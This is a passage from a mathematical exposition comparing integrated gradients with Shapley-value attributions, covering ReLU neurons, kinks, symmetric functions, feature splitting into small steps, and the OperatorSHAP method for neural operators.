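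With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), F = exp(x₁ + x₂) gives g(z) = exp(z₁)exp(z₂). The corner values are 1, e, e and e². Feature 1 contributes e − 1 if it is added first and e² − e if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, (e² − 1)/2 ≈ 3.195. Its IG is the integral of exp(2t) from 0 to 1, which is also (e² − 1)/2.

The multilinear extension of this game is M(z) = (1 + 1.718z₁)(1 + 1.718z₂). At the centre of the square, M is 3.456 and g is 2.718. Their derivatives along the diagonal are different too, but the averages are the same:

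| t | ∂g/∂z₁ | ∂M/∂z₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.718 |
| 0.5 | 2.718 | 3.195 |
| 1 | 7.389 | 4.671 |
| Average from 0 to 1 | 3.195 | 3.195 |

The factors have to match on the cube, and matching in the formula for F does not guarantee this. If we move the input to (1, 2), g becomes exp(z₁)exp(2z₂), whose factors differ. IG then gives 6.36 and 12.72, while the Shapley values are 7.21 and 11.88.

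The function h can also have kinks. With h(z) = max(0, z − ½) and two features, the product h(x₁)h(x₂) is zero at every corner except (1, 1), where it is ¼, so each Shapley value is 1/8. At the point (t, t) on the diagonal, the partial derivative with respect to either feature is zero up to t = ½ and t − ½ after that. Its integral from 0 to 1 is 1/8, so integrated gradients gives each feature the same value.

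Hama and colleagues give x₁x₂ + exp(x₁)exp(x₂) + cos(x₁)cos(x₂) as an example of what their result adds. They also point out its main limitation. Exchanging two variables in h(z₁)h(z₂) changes nothing, so every interaction term that the corollary covers is symmetric in its features, and they call such terms "still quite special". With coefficients allowed, the corollary covers every symmetric polynomial. For example,

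z₁²z₂ + z₁z₂² = (z₁ + z₁²)(z₂ + z₂²) − z₁z₂ − (z₁z₂)².

Neither z₁²z₂ nor z₁z₂² is covered by itself. In a trained network, two pixels or two words rarely have interchangeable effects.

IG can equal the Shapley value even when the interaction is not symmetric. IG gives feature 1 three quarters of z₁³z₂ and one third of z₁z₂². For 2z₁³z₂ + 3z₁z₂², feature 1's IG is therefore 1.5 + 1 = 2.5, which equals its Shapley value, half the total of 5. The two agree because IG exceeds the Shapley value by 0.5 on the first term and falls short by 0.5 on the second.

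### Agreement by symmetry

If exchanging any two features leaves g unchanged, the methods agree even if g is not multilinear. The features have the same marginal contributions, so their Shapley values are equal. Exchanging coordinates doesn't move a point on the diagonal, so the partial derivatives there are equal too, and so are the integrated gradients. Under both methods the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x'), so each feature gets (F(x) − F(x'))/n.

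For (x₁ + x₂)³ at the input (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the output is 8 and both methods give each feature 4. At (5, 1) they disagree because g is now (5z₁ + z₂)³, which isn't symmetric even though F is. The function (x₁ + 5x₂)³ isn't symmetric, but at the input (5, 1) it gives g = (5z₁ + 5z₂)³, which is. The output is 1,000 and both methods give each feature 500. For a single neuron, which applies a function to a weighted sum of its inputs, g is symmetric if weight times displacement is the same for every feature.

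Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can disagree even when the features have equal inputs, if the features play different roles in the function. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) uses the function x₁x₂² + x₃, with all three features going from 0 to 1. The two methods divide x₁x₂² differently because its exponents are unequal.

IG and the Shapley value can also differ when only some of the features are symmetric. In (x₁ + x₂)²x₃ at (1, 1, 1), features 1 and 2 are interchangeable, so each method gives them equal amounts, but this doesn't determine how much feature 3 gets. IG divides the output of 4 into 4/3, 4/3 and 4/3, and the Shapley value divides it into 7/6, 7/6 and 5/3.

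Testing only symmetric inputs can therefore miss a difference between IG and the Shapley value. Suppose a model applies a smooth nonlinear function to the sum of its n features, and the baseline is zero. The two methods agree when every feature is one, and they still agree if we set some of the ones to zero, since those features no longer change. We could test all 2ⁿ inputs of zeros and ones without finding a difference, but if the function is a cube, the two methods' attributions differ by 10 for each feature at (5, 1). A better test gives the features different displacements and unequal roles. It should also use several inputs, because the methods can agree by coincidence at one of them, as they do for the sigmoid unit.

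Averaging over baselines can also hide a difference between IG and the Shapley values. Ward and colleagues observe that the two are often close when both are averaged over a set of reference points. They expect the approximation to work best for nearly linear models and for reference points spread uniformly and independently.

The averages can even agree exactly when the methods disagree for every single baseline. Take x₁²x₂ at the input (1, 1), with the baselines (0, 0) and (2, 2):

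| Baseline | Change in output | IG, feature 1 | Shapley, feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| (2, 2) | −7 | −4.667 | −4.5 |
| Average | −3 | −2 | −2 |

The two baselines lie at equal distances on opposite sides of the input. The leading term of the gap is cubic in the displacements, so reversing all the displacements reverses its sign. For this function the gap has no other terms, so the two gaps cancel.

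The table gives the condition for each of the three questions. The function outside the class in one row is inside the class in the next, except in the last row, which uses one function for both examples, at two different inputs.

| Where the methods must agree | Functions for which they do | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input and every baseline | Among smooth functions, sums of a multilinear and an additively separable function | x₁x₂ + exp(x₁) | (x₁x₂)² |
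| Every input, one fixed baseline | Among functions with a convergent power series around the baseline, sums of one-variable functions of products of displacements | (x₁x₂)², baseline (0, 0) | (x₁ + x₂)³, baseline (0, 0) |
| One input, one baseline | All functions that satisfy n − 1 independent equations, including every function whose g is symmetric | (x₁ + x₂)³, from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | (x₁ + x₂)³, from (0, 0) to (5, 1) |

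## A single ReLU neuron and the minimum of two features

A ReLU network computes a function made of linear pieces that meet at kinks. A single neuron with two features is enough to show how a kink can make integrated gradients differ from the Shapley values.

Let F = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 2), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The neuron's pre-activation, the sum inside the ReLU, is −2 with no features present, 0 with only feature 1, −1 with only feature 2 and 1 with both. The output is therefore 1 at the corner of the square where both features are present and 0 at the other three. So M = z₁z₂, and each feature's Shapley value is 1/2.

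On the diagonal, the pre-activation is 3t − 2, so the neuron is active only for t above 2/3. Over the last third of the line, the partial derivatives are 2 for feature 1 and 1 for feature 2, and before it they are zero. IG therefore attributes 2 · 1/3 = 2/3 to feature 1 and 1/3 to feature 2.

| t | g(t, t) = max(0, 3t − 2) | M(t, t) = t² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
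| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5625 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Averaging the outputs or averaging the mask

A mask is a list of zeros and ones that sets each feature to its baseline value (0) or its input value (1). M(t, t) is the network's average output over random masks in which each feature takes its input value with probability t. The average of these masks is the point (t, t), and g(t, t) is the network's output there. Owen's integral uses the gradient of the average output over masks, while IG uses the gradient of the network's output at the average mask.

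At t = ½ all four masks are equally likely. Their pre-activations, −2, 0, −1 and 1, average −0.5, which is also the pre-activation at the averaged mask. The ReLU turns −0.5 into 0, so g(½, ½) = 0. But the neuron outputs 1 for one of the four masks and 0 for the others, so the average output is 0.25. By Jensen's inequality, the average output of any neuron with a convex activation function, such as a ReLU, is at least its output at the averaged mask. If many features each moved the pre-activation only slightly, the pre-activations of random masks would mostly stay close to their mean, and g and M would usually be close too.

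The derivatives differ in the same way. Feature 1 changes the output of a random mask only if feature 2 is present, which happens with probability t, so ∂M/∂z₁ = t. This averages 1/2 over the diagonal. At the averaged mask, feature 1 has no effect until t = 2/3, after which its derivative is 2.

We can turn g into M one feature at a time. Holding the other features fixed, we replace g, as a function of z₁, with the straight line between its values at z₁ = 0 and z₁ = 1. We then do the same for each remaining feature. The result is linear in each variable and still equals v at every corner, so it is M. If g is already linear in a feature, that feature's step changes nothing, so g can differ from M only if it is nonlinear in at least one feature. For the neuron, g is 0 at z₁ = 0 and z₂ at z₁ = 1, so the first step gives z₁z₂, which is already M.

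Such curvature can change the attributions only if it depends on another feature. The neuron's kink in z₁ is at z₁ = 1 − z₂/2, so it moves as z₂ changes.

The position of the kink also explains the exact split. In the unit square, the kink is the line from (1, 0) to (½, 1). Neither feature has any effect alone, so the whole output of 1 is a joint effect. This effect is spread evenly along the kink because the slope in x₁ jumps by the same amount everywhere along it. The diagonal crosses the kink at x₂ = 2/3, so feature 1's IG is the 2/3 of the joint effect below the diagonal, and feature 2's is the 1/3 above it.

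### A closed form for one neuron

IG has a simple formula for any neuron F = H(w · x + b), where w is the list of weights, b is the bias and H is the activation function. The derivative in feature i is wᵢH′(w · x + b). Along the line from x' to x, the pre-activation changes at the constant rate w · (x − x'), so integrating H′ gives the change in H divided by this rate:

IGᵢ = [F(x) − F(x')] · wᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ) / [w · (x − x')].

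Each feature's share of the change in output equals its share of the change in pre-activation. The activation function and the bias affect the total but not the shares. In the example, the two features contribute 2 and 1 to the pre-activation, so IG divides the output in the same ratio.

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) use this formula without the bias to bound how much IG can change when the input changes slightly. Their bound grows with the activation function's steepest slope and largest curvature, the size of the weights and the distance from the baseline.

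The formula fails if w · (x − x') = 0, because the contributions cancel and the pre-activation is constant along the line. If H is differentiable at that value, IGᵢ is wᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ) times the derivative of H there. For a sigmoid of x₁ − x₂ from (0, 0) to (1, 1), IG gives 0.25 and −0.25, while the Shapley values are 0.231 and −0.231.

The Shapley values of a neuron have no such rule, because they depend on H at the pre-activations of all the subsets. With two features, let aᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ) and let u₀ be the pre-activation at the baseline. Subtracting one Shapley value from the other gives

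φ₁ − φ₂ = H(u₀ + a₁) − H(u₀ + a₂).

The total depends only on H(u₀) and H(u₀ + a₁ + a₂). If a₁ and a₂ are distinct and nonzero, we can change the split by any amount without changing the total by changing H at u₀ + a₁ and u₀ + a₂. For a ReLU, changing the bias is enough to change the shares. The table shows this for max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − c), again between (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| c | IG | Shapley | Feature 1's share under IG | Feature 1's share under Shapley |
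|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1.667 and 0.833 | 1.75 and 0.75 | 67% | 70% |
| 1 | 1.333 and 0.667 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 67% | 75% |
| 1.5 | 1 and 0.5 | 1 and 0.5 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.667 and 0.333 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 67% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 0.333 and 0.167 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 67% | 50% |

At c = 0 the neuron never switches off inside the square, so the two methods agree. They also agree at c = 1.5, where the neuron does switch, because its pre-activation u is zero at the midpoint between baseline and input. The neuron's output max(0, u) equals u/2 + |u|/2. Exchanging the baseline and the input reverses the sign of u everywhere in the square, which leaves |u| unchanged. But the exchange also reverses the sign of every attribution, so all attributions of |u| must be zero under both methods. That leaves u/2, which is linear, and the two methods agree on linear functions.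 The argument works for any number of features, so IG equals the Shapley value for every ReLU neuron whose pre-activation is zero at the midpoint.

A neuron can also represent a vote. For the company whose shareholders hold 49, 49 and 2 percent, the input xᵢ is 1 if shareholder i votes in favour and 0 otherwise, and the weights are 49, 49 and 2. The activation function is 0 up to 50, rises linearly to 1 at 51 and stays there, so the neuron's output at each corner is the result of the vote. Each shareholder's Shapley value is again 1/3, whereas IG gives them 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, their shares of the votes.

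This example also suggests that nobody will find a short formula for the Shapley values of all neurons. Such a formula would give the Shapley–Shubik index of every weighted voting game, and computing that index is #P-complete in general.

### The minimum of two features

We can build the minimum of two features from one ReLU:

min(x₁, x₂) = x₂ − max(0, x₂ − x₁).

With the input (5, 1) and a zero baseline, the line from the baseline to the input is (5t, t). The minimum is x₂ along the whole line, so IG gives 0 to feature 1 and 1 to feature 2. If only one feature is present, the other is 0 and so is the minimum. The four corner values are therefore 0, 0, 0 and 1, and each Shapley value is 1/2.

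The neuron 2x₁ + x₂ − 2 has the same corner values, so M and the Shapley values are also the same. But IG gives the two features 2/3 and 1/3 for the neuron, and 0 and 1 for the minimum. In the unit square, the kink of the minimum runs from (0, 0) to (0.2, 1), above the diagonal, so IG assigns all of the joint effect to feature 2.

Sundararajan and Najmi use this example, but the February 2020 preprint of their paper mistakenly gives the Shapley values as 2.5 and −1.5. Under the paper's definition, an absent feature takes its baseline value, so both Shapley values are 1/2. A negative value is also impossible under that definition, because raising a feature never lowers the minimum, so no marginal contribution can be negative here.

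The printed numbers would be correct if the minimum ran only over the features that are present. Feature 1 alone would then be worth 5 and feature 2 alone 1. Adding feature 1 first would give contributions of 5 for feature 1 and −4 for feature 2, and adding feature 2 first would give 0 for feature 1 and 1 for feature 2. The averages are 2.5 and −1.5, so this may be where the numbers came from. The preprint interprets them as feature 1 increasing the minimum and feature 2 decreasing it, which doesn't apply to the correct values.

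Sundararajan and colleagues had already given the correct Shapley values for a similar case in 2017. For the input (1, 3), they report 1/2 for each feature, while IG gives everything to feature 1, the smaller one. They consider the choice between the two results somewhat subjective. IG credits the feature that limits the output along the line, and the Shapley value splits the credit equally because the output stays at zero unless both features change.

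However, IG attributions can change abruptly. With x₂ = 1, raising x₁ from 0.9 to 1.1 lowers feature 1's IG from 0.9 to 0, because feature 2 becomes the smaller one. Its Shapley value rises from 0.45 to 0.5. The minimum never decreases in x₁, so the drop in IG again violates demand monotonicity. Shapley values can't jump when F is continuous, because they are averages of differences between values of F.

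The maximum behaves in the opposite way because the minimum and the maximum add up to x₁ + x₂. At (5, 1), IG attributes 5 and 0, while the Shapley value attributes 4.5 and 0.5. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) notes that the maximum arises naturally as an interaction in ReLU networks and plots the large differences between the two methods for inputs between −1 and 1. With a zero baseline, feature 1's IG is x₁ if x₁ > x₂ and 0 if x₁ < x₂. The paper prints the condition as x₁ + x₂ > 0, which does not fit this baseline.

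### When the whole line lies on a kink

If we move the input of the minimum to (1, 1), the two features are equal at every point (t, t) on the line. The whole line lies on the kink, where the partial derivatives don't exist, so the formula for IG has no defined value.

Software still returns a number, because it assigns a value c to the derivative of max(0, u) at u = 0. Deep-learning libraries usually set c = 0. Applying the chain rule to x₂ − max(0, x₂ − x₁) gives a derivative of c in x₁ and 1 − c in x₂, so with c = 0 the attributions are 0 for feature 1 and 1 for feature 2. If we write the same function as x₁ − max(0, x₁ − x₂) and keep c = 0, the attributions are 1 and 0.

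These results violate two properties that Sundararajan and colleagues prove for IG: implementation invariance, which requires two networks that compute the same function to receive the same attributions, and symmetry, which requires equal attributions for interchangeable features with equal values. The usual check doesn't reveal the problem, because c and 1 − c add up to 1 for any c.

The software can even give all the credit to a feature that has no effect. The network

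x₁ + max(0, x₂ − x₁) − max(0, x₁ − x₂)

equals x₂ for every input. At (1, 1), with c = 0, both ReLUs contribute nothing to the gradient, so feature 1 gets 1 and feature 2 gets 0.

Setting c = ½ gives the right attributions for this network, and for the minimum if we want the symmetric answer. But no choice of c works for every network. Since max(0, u) − max(0, −u) = u, the chain rule gives the correct derivative at zero only if 2c = 1. Applying a ReLU twice has the same effect as applying it once, which requires c² = c, so c would have to be 0 or 1.

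Moving the baseline slightly doesn't settle the attributions either. For the minimum at (1, 1) with baseline (0.01, 0), x₂ stays below x₁ until the end of the path, so IG assigns 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. The baseline (0, 0.01) reverses these values. With a zero baseline, the Shapley values are both 1/2, and computing them requires no derivatives.

A randomly drawn real-valued input almost never puts the whole line on such a kink, but an image can. Suppose a unit without a bias computes the difference between two neighbouring pixels, and the baseline is black. If the pixels are equally bright in the image, they stay equal along the whole line, so the unit's pre-activation stays at zero.

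### What a ReLU network can satisfy

The minimum and the maximum of two features each need only one ReLU. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* notes that a maximum over more inputs is a series of two-input maxima, so we can rewrite networks with max pooling using only ReLUs. The following argument therefore also covers networks with max pooling.

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value give the same attributions for every pair of inputs in a box only if F is the sum of a multilinear function and an additively separable function there. A ReLU network can meet this condition only if its features do not interact in the box. Suppose F = m + s on the box, where m is multilinear and s is additively separable. F is linear in some small region of the box, so all its mixed derivatives ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ are zero in that region. The mixed derivatives of s are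 also zero, so those of m must be zero there too. They are polynomials, and a polynomial that is zero throughout a region is zero everywhere. So m contains no products of different features, and F is a sum of functions of one feature each.

A ReLU network can approximate x₁x₂ as closely as we like, but it can't equal x₁x₂ on any box. The only functions that a ReLU network can represent exactly and for which integrated gradients always equals the Shapley value are those without interactions, such as max(0, x₁) + |x₂|.

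Training does not necessarily find such a function even when the data come from one. Feng and colleagues simulated 10,000 samples from a sum of five one-feature functions, added noise and fitted ReLU networks to them. IG and the Shapley value agree exactly on the true function, but they differed on the fitted networks in a comparison at 100 random inputs, with the centre of the data as the baseline. Feng and colleagues do not consider the differences substantial. They were about equally large for three of the features and smaller for the other two. Any difference means that the fitted network has interactions that the true function lacks.

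For a single input and baseline, integrated gradients and the Shapley value are certain to agree if no ReLU switches between active and inactive anywhere in the box between the two points. Each ReLU then either passes on its pre-activation or outputs zero throughout the box, so the network is linear there. Both methods attribute to each feature its change from the baseline times the network's constant derivative with respect to that feature.

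IG can differ from the Shapley value even when no unit switches along the line from the baseline to the input. For the minimum at (5, 1), the pre-activation of max(0, x₂ − x₁) is −4t along this line, so the ReLU stays off. But it is on at the corner (0, 1), which the Shapley value uses and IG does not. The same can happen throughout a network without biases. If its baseline is zero, moving along the line only rescales every pre-activation, so no unit switches after the start. The gradient is then constant along the line, unless some pre-activation stays at zero, and a single gradient gives IG exactly. The Shapley values can still differ, because changing only some features can switch units.

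We can test whether a first-layer unit switches in the box by checking only two of the 2ⁿ corners. Its pre-activation is lowest when we switch on only the features that reduce it, and highest when we switch on only those that increase it. If both extremes have the same sign, the unit doesn't switch. For the neuron 2x₁ + x₂ − 2, the extremes are −2 and 1, so it switches. For deeper layers, we can compute lower and upper bounds layer by layer. These bounds may be wider than the true range, so they may have opposite signs even if the unit never switches.

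The condition is most likely to hold when the input is close to the baseline or differs from it in only a few features. If the baseline is a black image and the input is a photograph, the box contains every version of the photograph with some pixels dimmed by any amount, and many units of a typical network will switch somewhere in it. The methods can still agree if each switching unit depends on only one feature, or if the differences produced by separate units happen to cancel.

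### Sigmoid and softmax outputs

A classifier usually turns its scores into probabilities with a sigmoid for two classes or a softmax for more. These functions introduce curvature even if the scores are linear in the features. If the output is σ(w · x + b), where σ is the sigmoid and at least two weights wᵢ and wⱼ are nonzero, then its third derivative taken twice in xᵢ and once in xⱼ is wᵢ²wⱼσ‴. This is zero only at isolated values of w · x + b, so the output is neither multilinear nor the sum of a multilinear and an additively separable function.

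A softmax divides the exponential of one class's score by the sum of the exponentials for all classes. With two classes, this is a sigmoid of the difference between the scores. With more classes and linear scores, each probability still stays between 0 and 1. A multilinear function changes at a constant rate as one feature grows and the others stay fixed, so it would eventually leave this range unless it did not depend on that feature.

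Whether IG equals the Shapley value can therefore depend on which output we explain. The two disagree on the sigmoid of x₁ + x₂ at the input (4, 2) with a zero baseline, but for its logit, x₁ + x₂, both attribute 4 to feature 1 and 2 to feature 2. Sundararajan and colleagues define IG for a network whose output is between 0 and 1, such as a probability. Bhusal and colleagues explain the logit, the score before the softmax, as do Sarpong and Commey for problems with several classes.

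## Features split into many small parts

Owen's formula integrates the gradient of M, the multilinear extension of a game with finitely many players. The diagonal formula in Aumann and Shapley's 1974 book is for games with a continuum of players, and it integrates the gradient of the worth function itself. IG is this second formula with a network as the worth function. We can get from the first formula to the second by splitting each feature's change into small steps and treating every step as a player. As the steps get smaller, the sum of the Shapley values for a feature's steps approaches that feature's IG attribution.

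### Games with a continuum of players

Suppose a cooperative has so many members that no single member matters. The members own shares of several resources, such as land and machines, and what a group can produce depends only on the fraction of each resource it owns. Let μⱼ(S) be the fraction of resource j that the group S owns. The group's worth is then v(S) = f(μ₁(S), …, μₖ(S)), with f(0, …, 0) = 0.

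Suppose the members arrive at random times between 0 and 1, as in the second proof of Owen's formula. Nobody owns a noticeable part of anything, so the members present at time t almost surely own the fraction t of every resource. Neyman (2001), in *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players*, calls such a group a perfect sample of the players. Anyone who arrives at time t therefore joins a group worth f(t, …, t), and adds an amount that depends on the slopes of f at this point. Averaging over the arrival times gives the value of a group S:

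φ(S) = ∫₀¹ Σⱼ μⱼ(S) · (∂f/∂xⱼ)(t, …, t) dt.

In Owen's finite game, the players present at time t are a random subset whose worth varies, so the formula uses M, the average worth. In the continuum, almost every random group at time t has the same worth, f(t, …, t), so f replaces M.

IG is the case where the resources are the changes in the n features. A group that owns a fraction zⱼ of resource j can move feature j that fraction of the way from its baseline value to its input value. The group's worth f(z) is the interpolated network's output g(z) minus its output at the baseline, g(0). The owners of resource j together receive the integral of ∂g/∂zⱼ along the diagonal, which is IGⱼ.

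The formula is also accurate for large finite games if f has continuous derivatives. Neyman states that for any tolerance ε there is a limit δ such that, if no player's holdings exceed δ, each player's Shapley value differs from the diagonal integral by at most ε times the size of that player's holdings. The proof again uses random arrival times. The fraction of a resource that has arrived by time t has mean t, and its variance is at most t(1 − t) times the largest single holding. With 1,000 equal owners, the standard deviation at t = ½ is 1.6 percentage points.

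### Splitting x₁²x₂ into steps

For the earlier example F = x₁²x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the Shapley value gives each unsplit feature 1/2, while IG gives 2/3 to feature 1 and 1/3 to feature 2. Splitting each feature's change into m equal steps creates a game with 2m players. If k steps of feature 1 and l steps of feature 2 are present, the output is (k/m)² · (l/m).

We can apply Owen's formula to this larger game. Include each step of feature 1 with probability p and each step of feature 2 with probability q, all independently. The number K of feature 1's steps that are present has a binomial distribution, so K/m has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/m. The mean of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance, so the expected output is

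[p² + p(1 − p)/m] · q.

By the chain rule, the derivative in p is the sum of the derivatives for the m individual steps. On the diagonal, where p = q = t, it equals [2t + (1 − 2t)/m] · t. The steps of feature 1 therefore receive a total of

∫₀¹ [2t² + (t − 2t²)/m] dt = 2/3 + (1/m)(1/2 − 2/3) = 2/3 − 1/(6m).

The steps of feature 2 together receive the rest, 1/3 + 1/(6m). When m = 1, the totals are the ordinary Shapley values, and as m grows they approach IG.

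We can check m = 2 by hand. The output is linear in x₂, so splitting feature 2 makes no difference and we can leave it whole. The three players are then feature 2 and the two halves of feature 1. Feature 2 adds 0 if it arrives first, (½)² = 1/4 if it arrives second and 1 if it arrives last. Its Shapley value is the average of these, 5/12, which leaves 7/12 for feature 1.

The same argument works for any m. Feature 2 is equally likely to arrive after 0, 1, …, m steps of feature 1, so its Shapley value is the average of (k/m)² over k = 0, …, m. This average over evenly spaced points approximates the integral of t² from 0 to 1, which is feature 2's IG.

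| Steps per feature | x₁²x₂ at (1, 1), feature 1 | (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), feature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Shapley) | 0.500 | 170 |
| 2 | 0.583 | 175 |
| 5 | 0.633 | 178 |
| 10 | 0.650 | 179 |
| 100 | 0.665 | 179.9 |
| Limit (IG) | 0.667 | 180 |

For every polynomial of degree three or less, splitting each feature into m steps divides the gap between the Shapley value and IG by exactly m. In these polynomials, the two methods disagree only on terms like z₁²z₂, and splitting divides the gap on each such term by m. For other smooth functions, the gap is roughly proportional to 1/m once m is large enough, which may mean very large. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the Shapley values of feature 1's steps add up to 0.909 with ten steps and 0.984 with a hundred, while the feature's IG is 0.990.

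For a general network, the expected output with m steps per feature is the Bernstein polynomial of g. When m = 1, this polynomial is M. As m grows, it approaches g because the random inputs cluster around their average. If g has continuous derivatives, the polynomial's gradient also approaches the gradient of g. Each total is the integral of the polynomial's gradient along the diagonal, so the totals approach IG.

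### Random walks through a grid

Sundararajan and Najmi describe the same limit geometrically. The steps divide the cube into a grid, and each order of the nm steps gives a walk that follows the grid lines from the baseline to the input without turning back. All the walks are equally likely. With m = 1, the walks follow the edges of the cube, and as m grows they concentrate around the diagonal.

Suppose two features are split into 100 steps each. Of the first 100 steps taken in a walk, on average 50 belong to feature 1. The standard deviation is about 3.5 steps, or 3.5 percent of the feature's change, so a typical walk is a few percent away from the diagonal at its halfway point. With 10,000 steps per feature, the standard deviation falls to about 0.35 percent.

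The attributions depend on the slopes of F, which could be quite different a short distance from the diagonal, so staying close to it is not enough. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore require F to be smooth, though continuous derivatives are sufficient. ReLU networks don't have continuous derivatives, but the totals still approach IG if the line from baseline to input crosses the network's kinks at only finitely many points. This holds because the slopes are bounded and are continuous near every other point of the line.

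For example, the minimum of two features at (5, 1), with a zero baseline, has Shapley values of 1/2 each, while IG gives everything to feature 2. If each feature is split into m equal steps, with m at most five, each step of feature 1 raises it by at least 1, so the minimum equals x₂ once any of those steps is present. A step of feature 2 adds nothing only if it arrives before all m steps of feature 1, which happens with probability 1/(m + 1). The total for feature 1 is therefore 1/(m + 1), which falls from 1/2 to 1/6 as m goes from one to five. The total approaches 0 as m grows further.

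### Kinks along the diagonal and jumps

If the whole line lies on a kink, the totals may have no limit. One example is the minimum of three features that all go from 0 to 1. Near the diagonal, which feature is smallest at any moment is random, and only the smallest one can raise the minimum. With equal numbers of steps, each feature gets 1/3 by symmetry. But if feature 1 has vastly more steps than the other two, its progress hardly fluctuates, so it is the smallest only when both of the others are ahead of their average progress, which has a probability of about 1/4. Its total approaches 1/4, and the others get 3/8 each. The result therefore depends on how we split the features, however small the steps are. Neyman cites the minimum of three quantities, from Aumann and Shapley's book, as a game for which the Shapley values of finer and finer versions do not converge to a single limit.

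Jumps cause a different problem. The outcome of a weighted vote jumps at the quota and has a derivative of zero everywhere else, so an integral of gradients gives every voter zero. The Shapley values of many small voters still have a limit. Neyman proved that if every voter's weight is small compared with both the quota and the total votes minus the quota, any group's total Shapley value is close to its share of the votes. In the company with holdings of 49, 49 and 2 percent, each shareholder has a Shapley value of 1/3. If many small, independent owners held each block, the blocks' total Shapley values would be about 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02.

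We can recover this result by integrating before we differentiate. For a vote with worth f, compute

(1/ε) ∫ [f(t + εμ(S)) − f(t)] dt

over t from 0 to 1 − ε, and then let ε go to zero. The bracket is 1 only when the extra votes carry the total past the quota. This happens on an interval of length εμ(S), so the result is μ(S), the group's share of the votes.

*The Shapley value in the non differentiable case* (1988) averages derivatives taken at small random perturbations of the diagonal. Its formula covers glove markets as well as majority games. In a glove market, a group's worth is the number of complete sets of gloves it can assemble, so worth is a minimum, as in the example with three features. The paper proves that only one distribution of the perturbations gives a value with the required properties. These include symmetry, so each of the three features gets 1/3.

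### Pixels or segments, coordinates or tokens

The effect of splitting also matters when we choose features, because merging features into a group is the reverse of splitting. The IG of a group is always the sum of its members' IG, so we can calculate IG once for every pixel and later add up the results over any segments we choose.

The Shapley value of a group that enters or leaves as one player generally differs from the sum of its members' values. If a term of M contains k features, a of which belong to the group, the members together get a/k of the term's coefficient as separate players. As a single player, the group shares the coefficient equally with the k − a features outside it, so it gets 1/(k − a + 1). These fractions are equal only if a = 1 or a = k, so grouping can change the group's Shapley value only through terms that combine at least two of its members with at least one feature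 outside it. If M has no products of more than two features, as when F is quadratic, grouping does not change this value.

For example, a model might output the product of ten pixels, nine from an object and one from the background, with a black baseline. If each pixel is a player, the Shapley values of the object's pixels add up to 9/10 of the output. If the players are the object and the background, each gets 1/2. The object's IG is 9/10 in both cases. So when IG summed over segments differs from the segments' Shapley values, part of the difference may come from the grouping.

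For text, Shapley values usually treat tokens as players. If the players were embedding coordinates instead, the network would receive vectors that mix coordinates from the word and the baseline, and these vectors don't correspond to any word. The Shapley values of a token's coordinates also need not add up to the Shapley value of the token.

If a network has many inputs that each have little effect, the Shapley values can be close to IG without any splitting. Neyman's result for small players applies if the network is a smooth function of a few weighted sums and no single input contributes much to any of them. A wide, fully connected first layer may come close to meeting these conditions, but a convolutional layer does not, because each of its units takes input from only a few pixels.

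Making pixels smaller also has a different effect from making steps smaller. Let F be the average squared brightness of an image's left half times the average brightness of its right half, and let the image go from all black (0) to all white (1). If we switch whole pixels on, the squares have no effect, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, so each half gets 1/2 at every resolution. IG brightens all pixels together and gives the left half 2/3. Splitting each pixel's change into m steps gives the left half 2/3 − 1/(6m), as for x₁²x₂, for any number of pixels.

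### OperatorSHAP and finer grids

Neural operators, networks that take a whole function as input and return another function, always require a choice of resolution. For example, a neural operator might predict the temperature along a rod from its initial temperature, measured at 64 points or at 1,024. Each grid gives a different set of players. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) uses Aumann and Shapley's theory to define attributions for regions of space instead of grid points.

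Stiller and colleagues cover the domain with smooth, overlapping masks that add up to one everywhere. A coalition is any region S. If S contains 30 percent of a mask's mass, the input under that mask moves 30 percent of the way from the baseline to its actual value. The worth of S is the resulting change in the network's prediction at one chosen point. They prove that if the operator is continuously differentiable, this game has a unique Aumann–Shapley value, which the diagonal formula gives. They also prove that Fourier neural operators, a common architecture, meet this condition if their activation functions are smooth.

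Substituting the network into the formula gives integrated gradients (IG) for functions. Each mask gets the integral of the network's derivative in the direction of that mask's change, along the straight line from baseline to input. A region that contains half of a mask's mass gets half of that mask's IG.

As we divide the domain into smaller and smaller cells, the Shapley values of the resulting finite games converge to this value. Each small cell moves the input under a mask only part of the way, so refining the cells splits the change into steps. The theorem applies to one fixed set of masks, but in their experiments Stiller and colleagues use a new set at every resolution and switch each grid point fully on or off, because they find that this works best. They acknowledge this difference. It matters because switching smaller pixels on and off need not lead to IG, as the example with squared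 brightness shows.

OperatorSHAP is a second neural operator that predicts the attributions in a single pass. It is trained on random coalitions so that the predicted attribution density, summed over a coalition's area, matches the coalition's worth. The method therefore approximates the Shapley values at the given resolution, and these equal IG at best in the limit as the resolution increases.

Stiller and colleagues tested it on twelve data sets from physics, ten on regular grids and two on irregular meshes. For most data sets, they explained 30 test inputs at three prediction points each. They computed IG with 50 steps and compared it with a reference, a sampling estimate of the Shapley values that used 300,000 network evaluations per prediction point. The table shows median correlations with the reference and median errors relative to the reference's size.

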